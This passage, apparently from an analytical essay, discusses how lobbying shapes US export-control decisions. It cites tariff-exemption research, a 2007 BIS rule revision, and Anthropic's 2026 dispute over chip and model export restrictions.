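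Research on tariff exemptions offers a closer comparison to export licensing. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, studied companies that sought exemptions from the tariffs on Chinese goods in Trump's first term. Companies that had supported Republicans were more likely to get them, and those that had given to Democrats were less likely to. Officials decided these requests one at a time, as BIS now does for H200 licences. But BIS keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot run the same test on chip exports.

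The effect of lobbying on policy is hard to establish because firms lobby most when they are most threatened. Anthropic's spending, for example, rose in 2026 while it was in dispute with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. A simple comparison of companies would link high spending with harsh treatment, which could make lobbying seem to backfire. Lobbying can also look more effective than it is, since companies may spend on measures that are already likely to pass. Disclosure reports add to the difficulty because they give a total for each company without dividing it among issues. Rivals also lobby against each other, as Nvidia and Microsoft did over the GAIN AI Act, and their efforts may partly cancel out.

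The 2007 rule is a rare case in which we can see outside comments change a control list. According to Liu and colleagues, BIS reviewed its draft after companies and others raised concerns, then removed nearly a quarter of the product categories. It considered, in order of importance, each product's military use, how much of it the United States exported, and whether buyers could get it elsewhere. The comments clearly prompted the review, but BIS might have dropped some of those products without any pressure.

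Those criteria gave companies specific facts to argue about. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June 2026, pointing to a Chinese model that could do the same work. Lutnick lifted the order soon afterwards, but Anthropic had also made concessions, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded him. Because there are only a few developers and decisions depend on private meetings between executives and senior officials, researchers will probably have to rely more on documents and testimony than on statistics.
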